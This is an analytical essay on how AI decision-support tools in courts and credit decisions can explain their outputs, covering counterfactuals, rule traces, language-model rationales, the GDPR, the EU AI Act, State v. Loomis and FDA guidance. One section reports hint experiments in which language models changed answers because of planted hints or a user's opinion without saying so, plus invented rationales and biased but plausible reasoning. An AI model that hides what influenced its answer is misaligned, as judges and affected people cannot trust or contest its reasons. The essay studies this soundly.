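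Software produces a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the input that would reverse the output. The judge might read: "If the last payment had been before 10 March 2021, the result would be Not Satisfied." This tells her what to look for, though she still has to find the exhibit herself. Anyone can confirm the counterfactual by changing the date and running the tool again. The search must be limited to facts that matter in law, because if it can change any word, the smallest change that reverses the output might be to delete "sworn" from page 2.

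Counterfactuals work badly when a result has several independent grounds. Suppose the tool had recommended refusing judgment because the claim was late and because the company had not proved that it owned the debt. Fixing either problem alone would not change the result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, points out that testing one factor at a time then makes every factor look unnecessary. The study also notes that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still not help the person who lost. For example, if the tool mentioned only the date, the company could correct it, file again, and lose on ownership.

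### Rule traces and earlier cases

A rule-based system can record each rule as it applies it. For the debt claim, the trace might read:

- Rule: a claim is in time if the creditor files it within four years of the last payment
- Last payment: 2 May 2021
- Limit expires: 2 May 2025
- Filed: 10 March 2025
- Result: Satisfied

At the Dutch tax administration, Zuurmond and colleagues store rules and facts as points in a network, so that a user can trace a result back to the facts behind it. Such a trace is faithful because it displays the rules that produced the result. It follows the legal test, and the judge can reject a single line. If she changes the date from 2 May to 14 January, the result changes to "Not Satisfied" and the rest of the reasoning stays the same.

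The second line of the trace is the weak point, because a clerk or another program entered the date and the trace takes it as given. A builder could have the system return "undecided" when a file gives two dates for the same payment, as Bouche-Pillon and colleagues do when rules conflict. The trace would also omit any exception the programmers forgot, such as a rule that restarts the four years when a debtor acknowledges the debt in writing.

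A language model can be part of such a system. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes work by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The steps shown are the ones that produced the answer, although the translation can be wrong. Young notes that this method does not extend to open-ended questions that cannot be written as a program. It is easy to write a program that counts four years, but not one that decides whether to believe the complaint or the account history.

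Software can also explain a recommendation by showing earlier cases. It describes each case as a list of features, calculates how far apart the lists are, and retrieves the nearest cases. Guo and colleagues distinguish two versions. One shows the nearest case with the same predicted result, such as a claim the court granted to the same bank. The other shows the nearest case with a different predicted result, such as a claim the court refused because the account history contradicted the complaint. The refused claim would alert the judge to the problem and give her an argument against the recommendation.

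She is unlikely to get it, however. The case the software rates as nearest may share only the creditor and the size of the balance, whereas a lawyer looks for one that shares the facts that decided the ruling. The examples also show what produced the output only if the tool decides by comparing cases rather than looking them up afterwards. When Guo and colleagues tested explanations on medical data that included chest X-rays, each version alone carried more useful information than LIME's weights but far less than the patient's own data, so the judge would likewise still need the file.

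### Quotations and written rationales

The Default Assistant, the Stanford checker for debt cases, shows passages it has matched against the filing. For this claim, the judge would see the sentence "last payment was received on May 2, 2021", with a link to page 3 of the complaint. If the software also retrieved the account history, she would see the line for 14 January below it and notice the conflict at once. Highlighted text usually does not let a person verify an answer, but Fok and Weld treat extracts like these as a rare exception because they answer a factual question from a trusted source.

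A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the document. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion because it contained fabricated quotations, misdescribed rulings and a case that apparently never existed. An automatic search would have caught the fabricated quotations and the missing case, but a reader would still have had to open the real rulings to see that the opinion misdescribed them. In the debt case, the company's lawyer may have put the wrong date in the complaint, and an exact quotation would repeat the mistake.

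A language model's written rationale is the easiest of these explanations to read. For the debt claim, it might say, "The complaint was filed on 10 March 2025. The last payment was made on 2 May 2021, less than four years earlier. The claim is therefore timely." This addresses the legal test and looks like a rule trace written in sentences. But a rule trace records a calculation, while a model generates its rationale the same way as the rest of its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that this process gives the model no access to information about how it reached its prediction.

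The model may even give a reason to discount the exhibit, such as "The January date reflects the last scheduled instalment," which would sound reasonable even if nothing in the file supported it. The judge can check that sentence quickly if it has a page link, but otherwise she has to search 55 pages for a fact that may not be there.

The table rates a good version of each kind of explanation for the debt claim.

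| Kind | Legal test | Faithful | Verifiable | Gaps and uncertainty | Separate steps | Open to counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Rule trace | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Earlier cases | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Quotations with links | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
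| Written rationale | Yes | Not reliably | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

None of them meets all six conditions, but a designer can combine them. A rule trace could take its facts from linked quotations, and the tool could add the best opposing argument and a list of pages it did not read:

- Test: the creditor filed within four years of the last payment.
- Filed: 10 March 2025 (court stamp, page 1).
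- Last payment: 2 May 2021 (complaint, page 3) or 14 January 2021 (account history, page 41).
- Effect: in time by 53 days on the first date, late by 55 days on the second.
- Recommendation: Satisfied. The account history ends in February 2021, so it would not show a payment in May.
- Against: the company keeps the payment records and has produced none for May.
- Not read: pages 48 to 52, which are scanned images.

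Suppose the judge opens pages 48 to 52 and finds an April 2021 letter in which the company tells the defendant it has closed his account and sold the debt. She therefore doubts that he paid the company in May, rejects the recommendation, and writes that the only record of payments supports the January date. The recommendation was probably wrong, but the explanation was adequate because she could use it to find the weak step and replace that step with her own reasoning.

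### Whether language models' stated reasons are faithful

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This text looks like the account of the model's thinking that a judge would want. In April 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of whether it reflects that thinking. Researchers added a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is A. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both did so less often on harder questions.

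A similar problem could arise in the debt case if the file contained a note that the clerk thinks the claim is in time. The note might change the output from "Not Satisfied" to "Satisfied", while the rationale mentions only dates.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The hints acknowledged least often were the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and the user's opinion (53.9%), both of which are common in legal work. If a judge tells an assistant which way she leans before asking for an analysis, the assistant may repeat her view and give legal reasons for it without mentioning her influence.

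She is also likely to see the model's final answer, which is less informative than its reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A tool that displays only the final answer would therefore hide most of the evidence that a hint had mattered.

Newer models still have this problem. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models, several of them from 2026, found that all of them sometimes followed wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed the hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them. The results are hard to compare exactly because many commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning. Scores also depend on how the transcripts are graded. The same transcripts scored much lower for faithfulness when Claude 3 Opus graded them than when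 Claude Opus 4.8 did, and Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure the right thing. *From Plausible to Actionable* considers existing methods unsuitable for a model's explanations of itself, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run proves little. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, the evaluation organisation METR treats the reasoning less as an account of how the model thinks and more as a scratchpad for difficult tasks, which can leave out some influences and still contain much of the work.

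*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for both views. Reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, but a model can also keep writing reasons long after its answer is fixed. The hint tests used multiple-choice exam questions, and a model can follow a hint without any reasoning. Comparing documents in a long file may require more reasoning, which should make the text more faithful, but stated reasoning was less faithful on harder exam questions. The evidence does not support a single faithfulness rate for legal work, but it is strong enough that a judge should not assume a rationale mentions everything that affected the result.

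*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test that a court can run on its own tool. Researchers change the factor that was decisive in the model's stated reasoning and check whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. In a copy of the debt file, the court could move every mention of the last payment back to 2019. If the tool still recommends "Satisfied", the dates did not produce that output. The court could also replace the bank's name with that of a small shop, which should not change the recommendation. Before adopting the tool, the court would have to repeat each run several times on many old files.

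### When sound reasons are enough

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to the quality of individual decisions. A path through a maze is good if it reaches the exit, no matter how the software found it. The same is true of much of the debt case. Once the judge has opened page 3 and page 41 and counted the years, she knows what follows from each date, and it makes no difference whether the tool did the same arithmetic.

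The argument depends on sound reasons, which a correct answer does not guarantee. Barot describes a study by Jin and colleagues in which a model often chose the right diagnosis, sometimes more often than doctors did, but misread the medical image in its explanation. A doctor who noticed the mistake might reject a correct diagnosis, and one who could not see the image might believe a false description of it.

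Sound reasons are also not enough when they can be given for either choice. A judge deciding which document to believe might prefer the complaint because a lawyer signed it, or the account history because the company recorded payments there as they arrived. Suppose the tool prefers whichever document favours the creditor when the creditor is a large bank, and the other document when the creditor is a small shop. Every rationale would be reasonable and every quotation accurate. A judge who checked them all would still treat debtors unequally, and could not discover this from any single file.

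Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a model or predict how it will perform on new cases. Unequal treatment based on facts such as the creditor's size is a fault developers would want to debug, but it also affects the judge, because she adopts it with each recommendation she follows. When an answer can be checked, she can therefore verify it instead of relying on a faithful explanation. When the question calls for judgment, she needs either a faithful explanation or test results showing that such facts do not change the output.

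If she has neither, she can still treat the rationale as she would a lawyer's brief. A judge knows that a brief is one-sided and expects to hear from the other party, so she does not ask whether the advocate believes the argument. A tool could encourage users to read its text this way by labelling it "arguments for this result" and showing the arguments against beside it, instead of presenting it as an account of how the tool reached its conclusion.

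### What no explanation of the output can reveal

Checking an explanation can catch what Williams calls errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misstated holding. It helps much less with errors of omission, such as a missing fact or authority. A judge in New York, for example, complained of AI-generated filings that ignored binding appeal court rulings.

The judge can at least dispute the rationale "The last payment was made on 2 May 2021". If a rationale reports only what the complaint contains, as in "The complaint puts the last payment at 2 May 2021", every sentence in it is true, so the judge can't discover that it leaves out page 41 by checking those sentences.

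Better explanations do not solve this problem if the tool never retrieved the relevant page. Two files might be identical except for the account history on page 41, which dates the last payment to 14 January 2021 in one file and 2 May in the other. If the software passes only the first 12 pages to the model, the model receives the same input for both files and, apart from random variation, gives the same recommendation. Any weights, counterfactual, quotations or written reasons computed from that input and output will also be the same, so the judge cannot tell from them which file she has.

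Instead, she needs information about the search. If a note showed that the tool had read pages 1 to 12 of 55, she would still not know about the January payment, but she would know that nobody had looked at the exhibits. She could then check the exhibits for payment dates without reading them in full. A counterfactual can also help by giving her something to look for, such as "before 10 March 2021", but only if she has a reason to doubt that the tool has already looked.

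A court can also measure how often the search fails. Williams compares legal drafting with technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed collection of documents for a lawsuit. Lawyers using it can calculate recall, the share of the relevant documents that the software found. A debt file is also a fixed collection. Suppose court staff go through 200 old files by hand and find 500 statements of a payment date, of which the tool had retrieved 460. Its recall is 92%, and every explanation could include a warning that the tool missed about one date in twelve in testing.

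Williams cautions that such statistics do not apply to a software-generated document, because it is a single piece of writing and not a selection from a known set. Legal research poses a related difficulty because nobody has a complete list of the authorities that might matter. The losing side in a contested case has a strong motive to look for authorities the tool missed, but a default case lacks that safeguard, so the list of what the tool did not read matters more there.

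### Judges' hidden reasons

These conditions may seem to hold software to a higher standard than courts apply to judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal from a war crimes conviction. In some versions, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others the defendant ridiculed the tribunal. The versions also differed in whether an earlier decision supported the conviction. When it did, all the judges with the unsympathetic defendant upheld the conviction, but only 40% of those with the sympathetic defendant did. No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

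Each of those groups had only about eight judges, and Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's intent. But a judge who took that view could have written it down. As in the hint tests, something appears to have changed the answer without being mentioned in the stated reasons.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, discuss the universal inscrutability argument. Its proponents say that nobody can inspect the workings of a judge's brain, so the law should not demand more insight into a machine's and should require the same explanation from both. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that people are not black boxes in the way that matters, because an official can be asked which considerations moved her, and the law generally accepts and examines her answer.

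Slosser and Olsen reply that the law requires justification, not motives. An agency's reasons must show that its decision complies with the law, and an official who gives them speaks for the institution, whatever her own motives. If software can produce equally good justifications, they do not object to its lack of motives. They even suggest that software might be preferable to a human, because people tend to invent flattering explanations of their own behaviour.

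The reply is right about what the parties can usually demand. The man in the debt case is entitled to a ruling that the facts and the law support, but not to a report on the judge's brain or the model's internal calculations. The reply also explains why the six conditions include the legal test and the chance to answer with a counter-argument, since both concern justification.

What caused a decision can still matter. A judge who took a bribe cannot defend her ruling by giving good reasons for it, and an employer who rejected April because of her race cannot defend the rejection by citing the other candidates' experience. A justification written by software also doesn't show that the judge weighed anything. She can sign an excellent one without opening the file, and an adequate explanation is supposed to help her avoid that silent deference.

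Courts deal with judges' hidden motives indirectly, through rules on conflicts of interest, panels of several judges, and appeals. Software can be checked more directly because, unlike a judge, it can decide the same case many times with no memory of having seen it before. Posner and Saran ran the war crimes appeal through OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times for each combination of defendant and precedent, and found that sympathy made no significant difference to its decisions. A court could test the debt tool the same way, changing only the creditor's name.

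## What the law requires tools and decision-makers to explain

Lawmakers have written separate rules for people affected by a decision and people who use the tool. In Europe, data-protection law gives people the right to learn how an automated decision about them was made, while the AI Act will require suppliers to help users interpret a tool's output. None of these rules covers all six conditions of an adequate explanation, and the main ones for court tools do not apply until December 2027. The United States has no general law of this kind, but its test for medical software describes what a judge needs better than any rule about courts does.

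### The affected person's right under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person explicitly consents to. If an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision.

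Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score the company disclosed to her showed very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

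A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information CK should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

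The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

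The explanation must also help CK contest the decision, since that is the purpose of the right, and she cannot usefully do so without understanding why the decision went against her. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, because a plausible account of her credit would not be enough if the company had used some other method. The court said less about verification. CK can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, but the court did not give her the other people's scores that the expert thought she needed.

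Dun & Bradstreet had also objected that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to anything that would expose one. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), stresses that people should understand which of their data the company used and how.

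### Technical explanations under the ruling

The ruling leaves companies to choose a method of explanation, and the common ones do not serve CK equally well. In this invented example, a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and requires 50. A woman scores 41. The lender reruns its model with one fact changed at a time:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | Refused |
| A different postcode | 53 | Accepted |
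| Ten years older | 51 | Accepted |
| One more year of paid phone bills | 44 | Refused |

The lender could give her a faithful counterfactual by telling her only that she would have succeeded if she were ten years older, but this would leave out the postcode, which matters more and which she might have good grounds to challenge. The table is much better because it is short, it shows the extent of each change, as the CJEU suggested, and a court could confirm it by running the model again. If the lender has her old address on file, she now knows that this mistake may be why she was refused the loan.

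Feature weights from a program such as LIME are harder to reconcile with the judgment. LIME only approximates the model, so its weights may not be the principles the lender "actually applied". A lender could defend them, but only with test results showing that the approximation is close for applicants like her. A language model's written rationale is weaker still, because the model may leave out a fact that changed its answer, as happened in the hint experiments.

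Even with the full table, she cannot tell whether the lender may lawfully refuse her because of where she lives. To know that, she would need a justification, which Article 15 does not require. Kolářová and Schmude's proposal to give affected persons arguments on both sides of such questions therefore goes further than the CJEU did.

### When a human signs the decision

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exclude every tool whose recommendation a human must approve. The CJEU's earlier SCHUFA ruling narrowed that exclusion. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the ruling treats a credit score as an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, performing or ending a contract. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet even though it was the phone operator that had refused her.

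A person may have no right to learn the logic behind a decision-support tool's score if an official weighs it against everything else in the file. She has a good argument for that right if the official signs whatever the score suggests, but she would have to show that he deferred to it. Silent deference is rarely visible in a single file, so the people with the strongest claim to an explanation may be unable to prove it.

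The GDPR is also of little help to a defendant in a bail hearing. When public authorities process personal data to prosecute offences, a separate directive applies, and its right of access does not mention the logic involved.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the system) takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk AI, so the right to an explanation still applies when a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, she can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

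The main elements of a court's decision should already be in its written reasons. Article 86 adds an account of the tool's role. In the debt case with two payment dates, the defendant could learn that the tool recommended "Satisfied", and that the judge opened the account history and rejected the recommendation because of it. Or he could learn that nobody opened the account history. But Article 86 does not require an explanation of the model's logic, so he might learn that the tool influenced the decision but not why its recommendation favoured the company. The right under Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it.

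### What the AI Act will give the tool's user

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must also describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

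Article 14, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. These people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

Some of the required information would help a judge. If the debt tool's instructions said how often it misses a payment date, she would know to check the file for missed dates. But most of the required information describes the tool in general, and she needs to know what it did with this file. A supplier could reasonably argue that a manual and an accuracy figure satisfy Article 13. The best counterargument is that nobody can interpret a recommendation to grant judgment without knowing the facts and rules behind it, so the general duty of transparency already requires reasons for this kind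 of output.

The duty about automation bias is weaker still, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. A warning on the screen would not give the Los Angeles court attorneys more time to read a file. Neither article sets how much time the person overseeing a tool must have.

### Which court tools are high-risk

These duties apply only to tools that the Act classes as high-risk. According to *Recital 61*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the class includes tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, because of the danger of bias, error and opacity. It also includes some tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

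The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the European Commission's examples of which software is high-risk and which is not. Software that drafts rulings is high-risk, even for small claims and unpaid debts that nobody disputes. So is software that reads the facts of a case, picks the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply. Software that searches a database by keyword or area of law is not high-risk.

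Whether the high-risk rules apply also depends on when the tool is used. If a judge has already drafted her decision, a program that improves the draft's style falls outside the rules. So does one that compares the draft with the file and lists factual questions she has not addressed, provided that it does not suggest answers. This fits the idea of decision authority well, because she judges the case before using either program.

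The Commission is less convincing about timelines. It places software that reconstructs a chronology from the evidence outside the class because it treats this as organising material. But such software has to choose which events to include. If it builds a timeline of the debt case from the complaint and leaves out the account history, the judge will see one payment date and no conflict. This would mislead her as badly as a wrong recommendation, and the supplier would not have to give her any of the information that Articles 13 and 14 require.

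These boundaries may still change. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that they exclude lawyers' tools from the high-risk class because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same research tool can therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does.

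### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the new date, 2 December 2027, applies to the administration of justice.

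| Duty | Owed to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Affected person | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, new court tools | User | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, older tools for public authorities | User | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, but the article gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and the rules that class systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A debtor could argue that Article 86 applies sooner because it refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which already exists. A court could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. The debtor's reading fits the wording better, since legislators moved the other dates and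 could have moved this one, but it would create a right to explanations before suppliers have to provide the information courts need to give those explanations.

The high-risk duties do not immediately apply to a system put on the market before December 2027, unless the supplier significantly changes its design. The supplier can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendment sets no such deadline for tools that only private arbitrators use, so an unchanged one might never have to comply.

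The amendment also weakened an existing duty. Since February 2025, organisations had had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's new wording, they need only support the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. For the next year, a European judge with a new drafting tool can expect some training but has no right under the Act to an explanation of the tool's drafts.

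### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case allowed a court to use a score whose workings nobody in the courtroom could examine. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A COMPAS assessment in his sentencing report rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge referred to the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

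Loomis could see his scores and the answers that went into them, but not how the company weighed those answers or turned them into a score, because it treated its method as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He also argued that a score built on data about groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have used his sex as a factor.

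In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's three arguments against the use of a risk assessment at his sentencing. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers used to produce his score, since they came from public records or from him, and that the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the score. The court accepted that using sex made the tool more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in choosing the sentence. The judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the assessment.

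The first of these reasons is the weakest, because checking the inputs to a calculation does not reveal a mistake in the calculation itself. In the earlier shoplifting example, the defence could work out how much the outdated charge mattered because the points are public. If Loomis had found a wrong answer in his report, he could have had it corrected, but he could not have told the judge how much it mattered. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

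The court did limit the use of the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
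- some studies have asked whether the tool wrongly rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge good reasons to be cautious, but they are the same in every case. She learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about this defendant, so she has no way to decide how much to discount it. The duty to name independent factors is more useful because it makes her look at the rest of the file. But a judge who has deferred to the score can usually find such factors afterwards, since a criminal record that raises the score will also support a longer sentence.

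The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the ruling stands, though it binds only Wisconsin's courts. Other courts and lawmakers have been less willing to accept secrecy. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that the school district violated due process by relying on secret performance scores they could not check. In 2019 Idaho's legislature went further, barring trade-secret claims over pretrial risk tools in criminal cases and giving defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores.

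### A stricter test for medical software

In the United States, the most explicit rule about explaining recommendations to a professional protects doctors. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for clinical decisions is not a medical device, which frees its makers from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which software qualifies. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the agency's reading of the four criteria:

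1. the software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces;
2. it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
3. it supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations;
4. it is intended to let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion covers much of what a judge needs. A doctor may give a recommendation weight but must decide mainly on her own judgment. The software must also be intended to give her access to the basis for the recommendation, so a company that keeps the basis secret cannot meet the criterion.

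To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling:

- state its purpose and who should use it;
- list the medical information it needs as input;
- describe in plain language how its makers developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical validation;
- show, with each output, the relevant facts about the patient and anything else known or unknown that she should consider.

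The agency expects this even from complex or proprietary software. It also warns against information overload, and asks makers to put the facts that matter most to the decision first and keep further detail available. The last item in the list is similar to the condition that an explanation should state what the tool did not consider. For example, the tool should report a missing blood test next to the recommendation instead of in a manual.

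The FDA considers how urgent a decision is because urgency makes automation bias worse. Faruq and Deoras say that a doctor who must act at once cannot adequately consider other information. A tool meant for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however much explanation it provides. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from factors such as blood pressure and smoking can satisfy the criterion, but software that predicts the same problems in the next 24 hours fails it. Similarly, a tool may suggest a course of care for chronic back pain, but one that does so for acute back pain after an accident remains a regulated device.

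One of the two notable changes that the January 2026 guidance made to the 2022 version was to move urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The 2022 version treated urgent advice as if it were not a recommendation. The new placement makes more sense, because the problem with urgent advice is that nobody has time to review it.

The other change is that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives one answer when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Such software may now recommend a specific antibiotic, for example, when no other is appropriate. The FDA still holds that software must otherwise offer professionals options rather than a single directive.

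### Would the test work in court?

The fourth criterion gives sensible results when applied to the tools in this field. COMPAS would fail because neither the judge nor the defendant can review how it reaches a score. The Public Safety Assessment would do much better because its factors, points and conversion tables are public. The Default Assistant shows the passages behind each recommendation, so it would probably pass if reviewers had time to read them.

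Time is the main difficulty. The FDA's reason for caution in emergencies applies equally to court staff, who are usually short of time because of their workload. Nevada's referees could not independently review a long transcript in the few minutes their department planned. A court version of the test should therefore cover how long the review takes and whether the court will allow that much time.

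The rule about single answers would also be useful. The question of whether a creditor sued within four years may have only one right answer once the date of the last payment is clear, and a tool could reasonably give it. But when two parents disagree about their children's school, each has arguments that could win. A tool would fail the third criterion if it gave the judge a single ruling in their case, but could pass if it set out the arguments and evidence for each outcome.

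Other parts of the medical test are harder to apply in court. Clinical validation compares a tool's predictions with what happened to patients, and a court can do the same only for questions whose answers can be checked. The medical test also covers only the professional, since a patient is not trying to defeat an opponent's argument. In court, the parties also need to see the basis for a recommendation, because they are most likely to know what is wrong with it.

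The criterion also depends on what the maker intends. A supplier could satisfy the criterion's wording by labelling every draft ruling "for independent review", even if judges sign most of them within a minute. The FDA partly guards against this by also considering how automated the tool is and how urgent the decision is. A court would get better evidence by measuring how long judges spend on the file and how often they change the draft.

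Medical software companies have a reason to pass the test, because those that fail face regulation as device makers. No agency regulates tools used in American courts if they fail. But a court could refuse to buy software that fails the test, or an appeal court could treat reliance on such software as a ground for reviewing the decision. Either would give suppliers a similar reason to disclose how their tools work.

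### Whether the ordinary duty to give reasons is enough

Judges and officials had to give reasons for their decisions long before they had decision-support tools. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this duty in the right to good administration. American courts have held since *SEC v Chenery* (1943) that they can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision on new grounds later. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada required officials' reasons to deal with the central concerns the parties raised.

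Slosser and Olsen argue that human and machine justifications should meet the same standard, and they see no need for a special right to explanations of AI. If a tax office must tell a taxpayer which rule applies and which facts satisfy it, she should receive the same quality of reasons whether an official or a program prepared them. This approach is practical because the duty to give reasons already exists and covers tools that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. It also keeps attention on whether the decision is lawful, which a list of feature weights cannot show.

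Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, start from the same legal tradition and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They identify four purposes of giving reasons:

- making a better and more just decision;
- supporting due process, including the chance to contest the decision;
- respecting the human agency of the person affected and of the person deciding;
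- strengthening the decision-maker's authority by making decisions easier to accept.

The first purpose depends on how people behave when they know they must explain themselves. An official who expects to write reasons works more slowly and carefully, worries about her reputation, and may drop a result she cannot defend. A model is not subject to this pressure, and an explanation generated after its output does not change that output.

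Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find explanations of AI similarly unsuited to the second and third purposes. Technical explanations rarely resemble legal reasons, which usually appeal to a rule or principle broader than the case. A machine also has no agency to express, and it is doubtful that its explanations respect the person's agency. Their greatest worry is that such explanations serve the fourth purpose very well, because a fluent explanation can make people accept a decision whether or not it is right. Companies or language models could exploit this. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation may sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect.

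Their argument about due process goes too far. CK could not argue with "equal weighting", but if she learned that a different address would have changed the result, she could look for an error or challenge the use of her address. That explanation would help her contest the decision even though it contains no legal principle. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided two years after their paper, requires explanations that serve this purpose.

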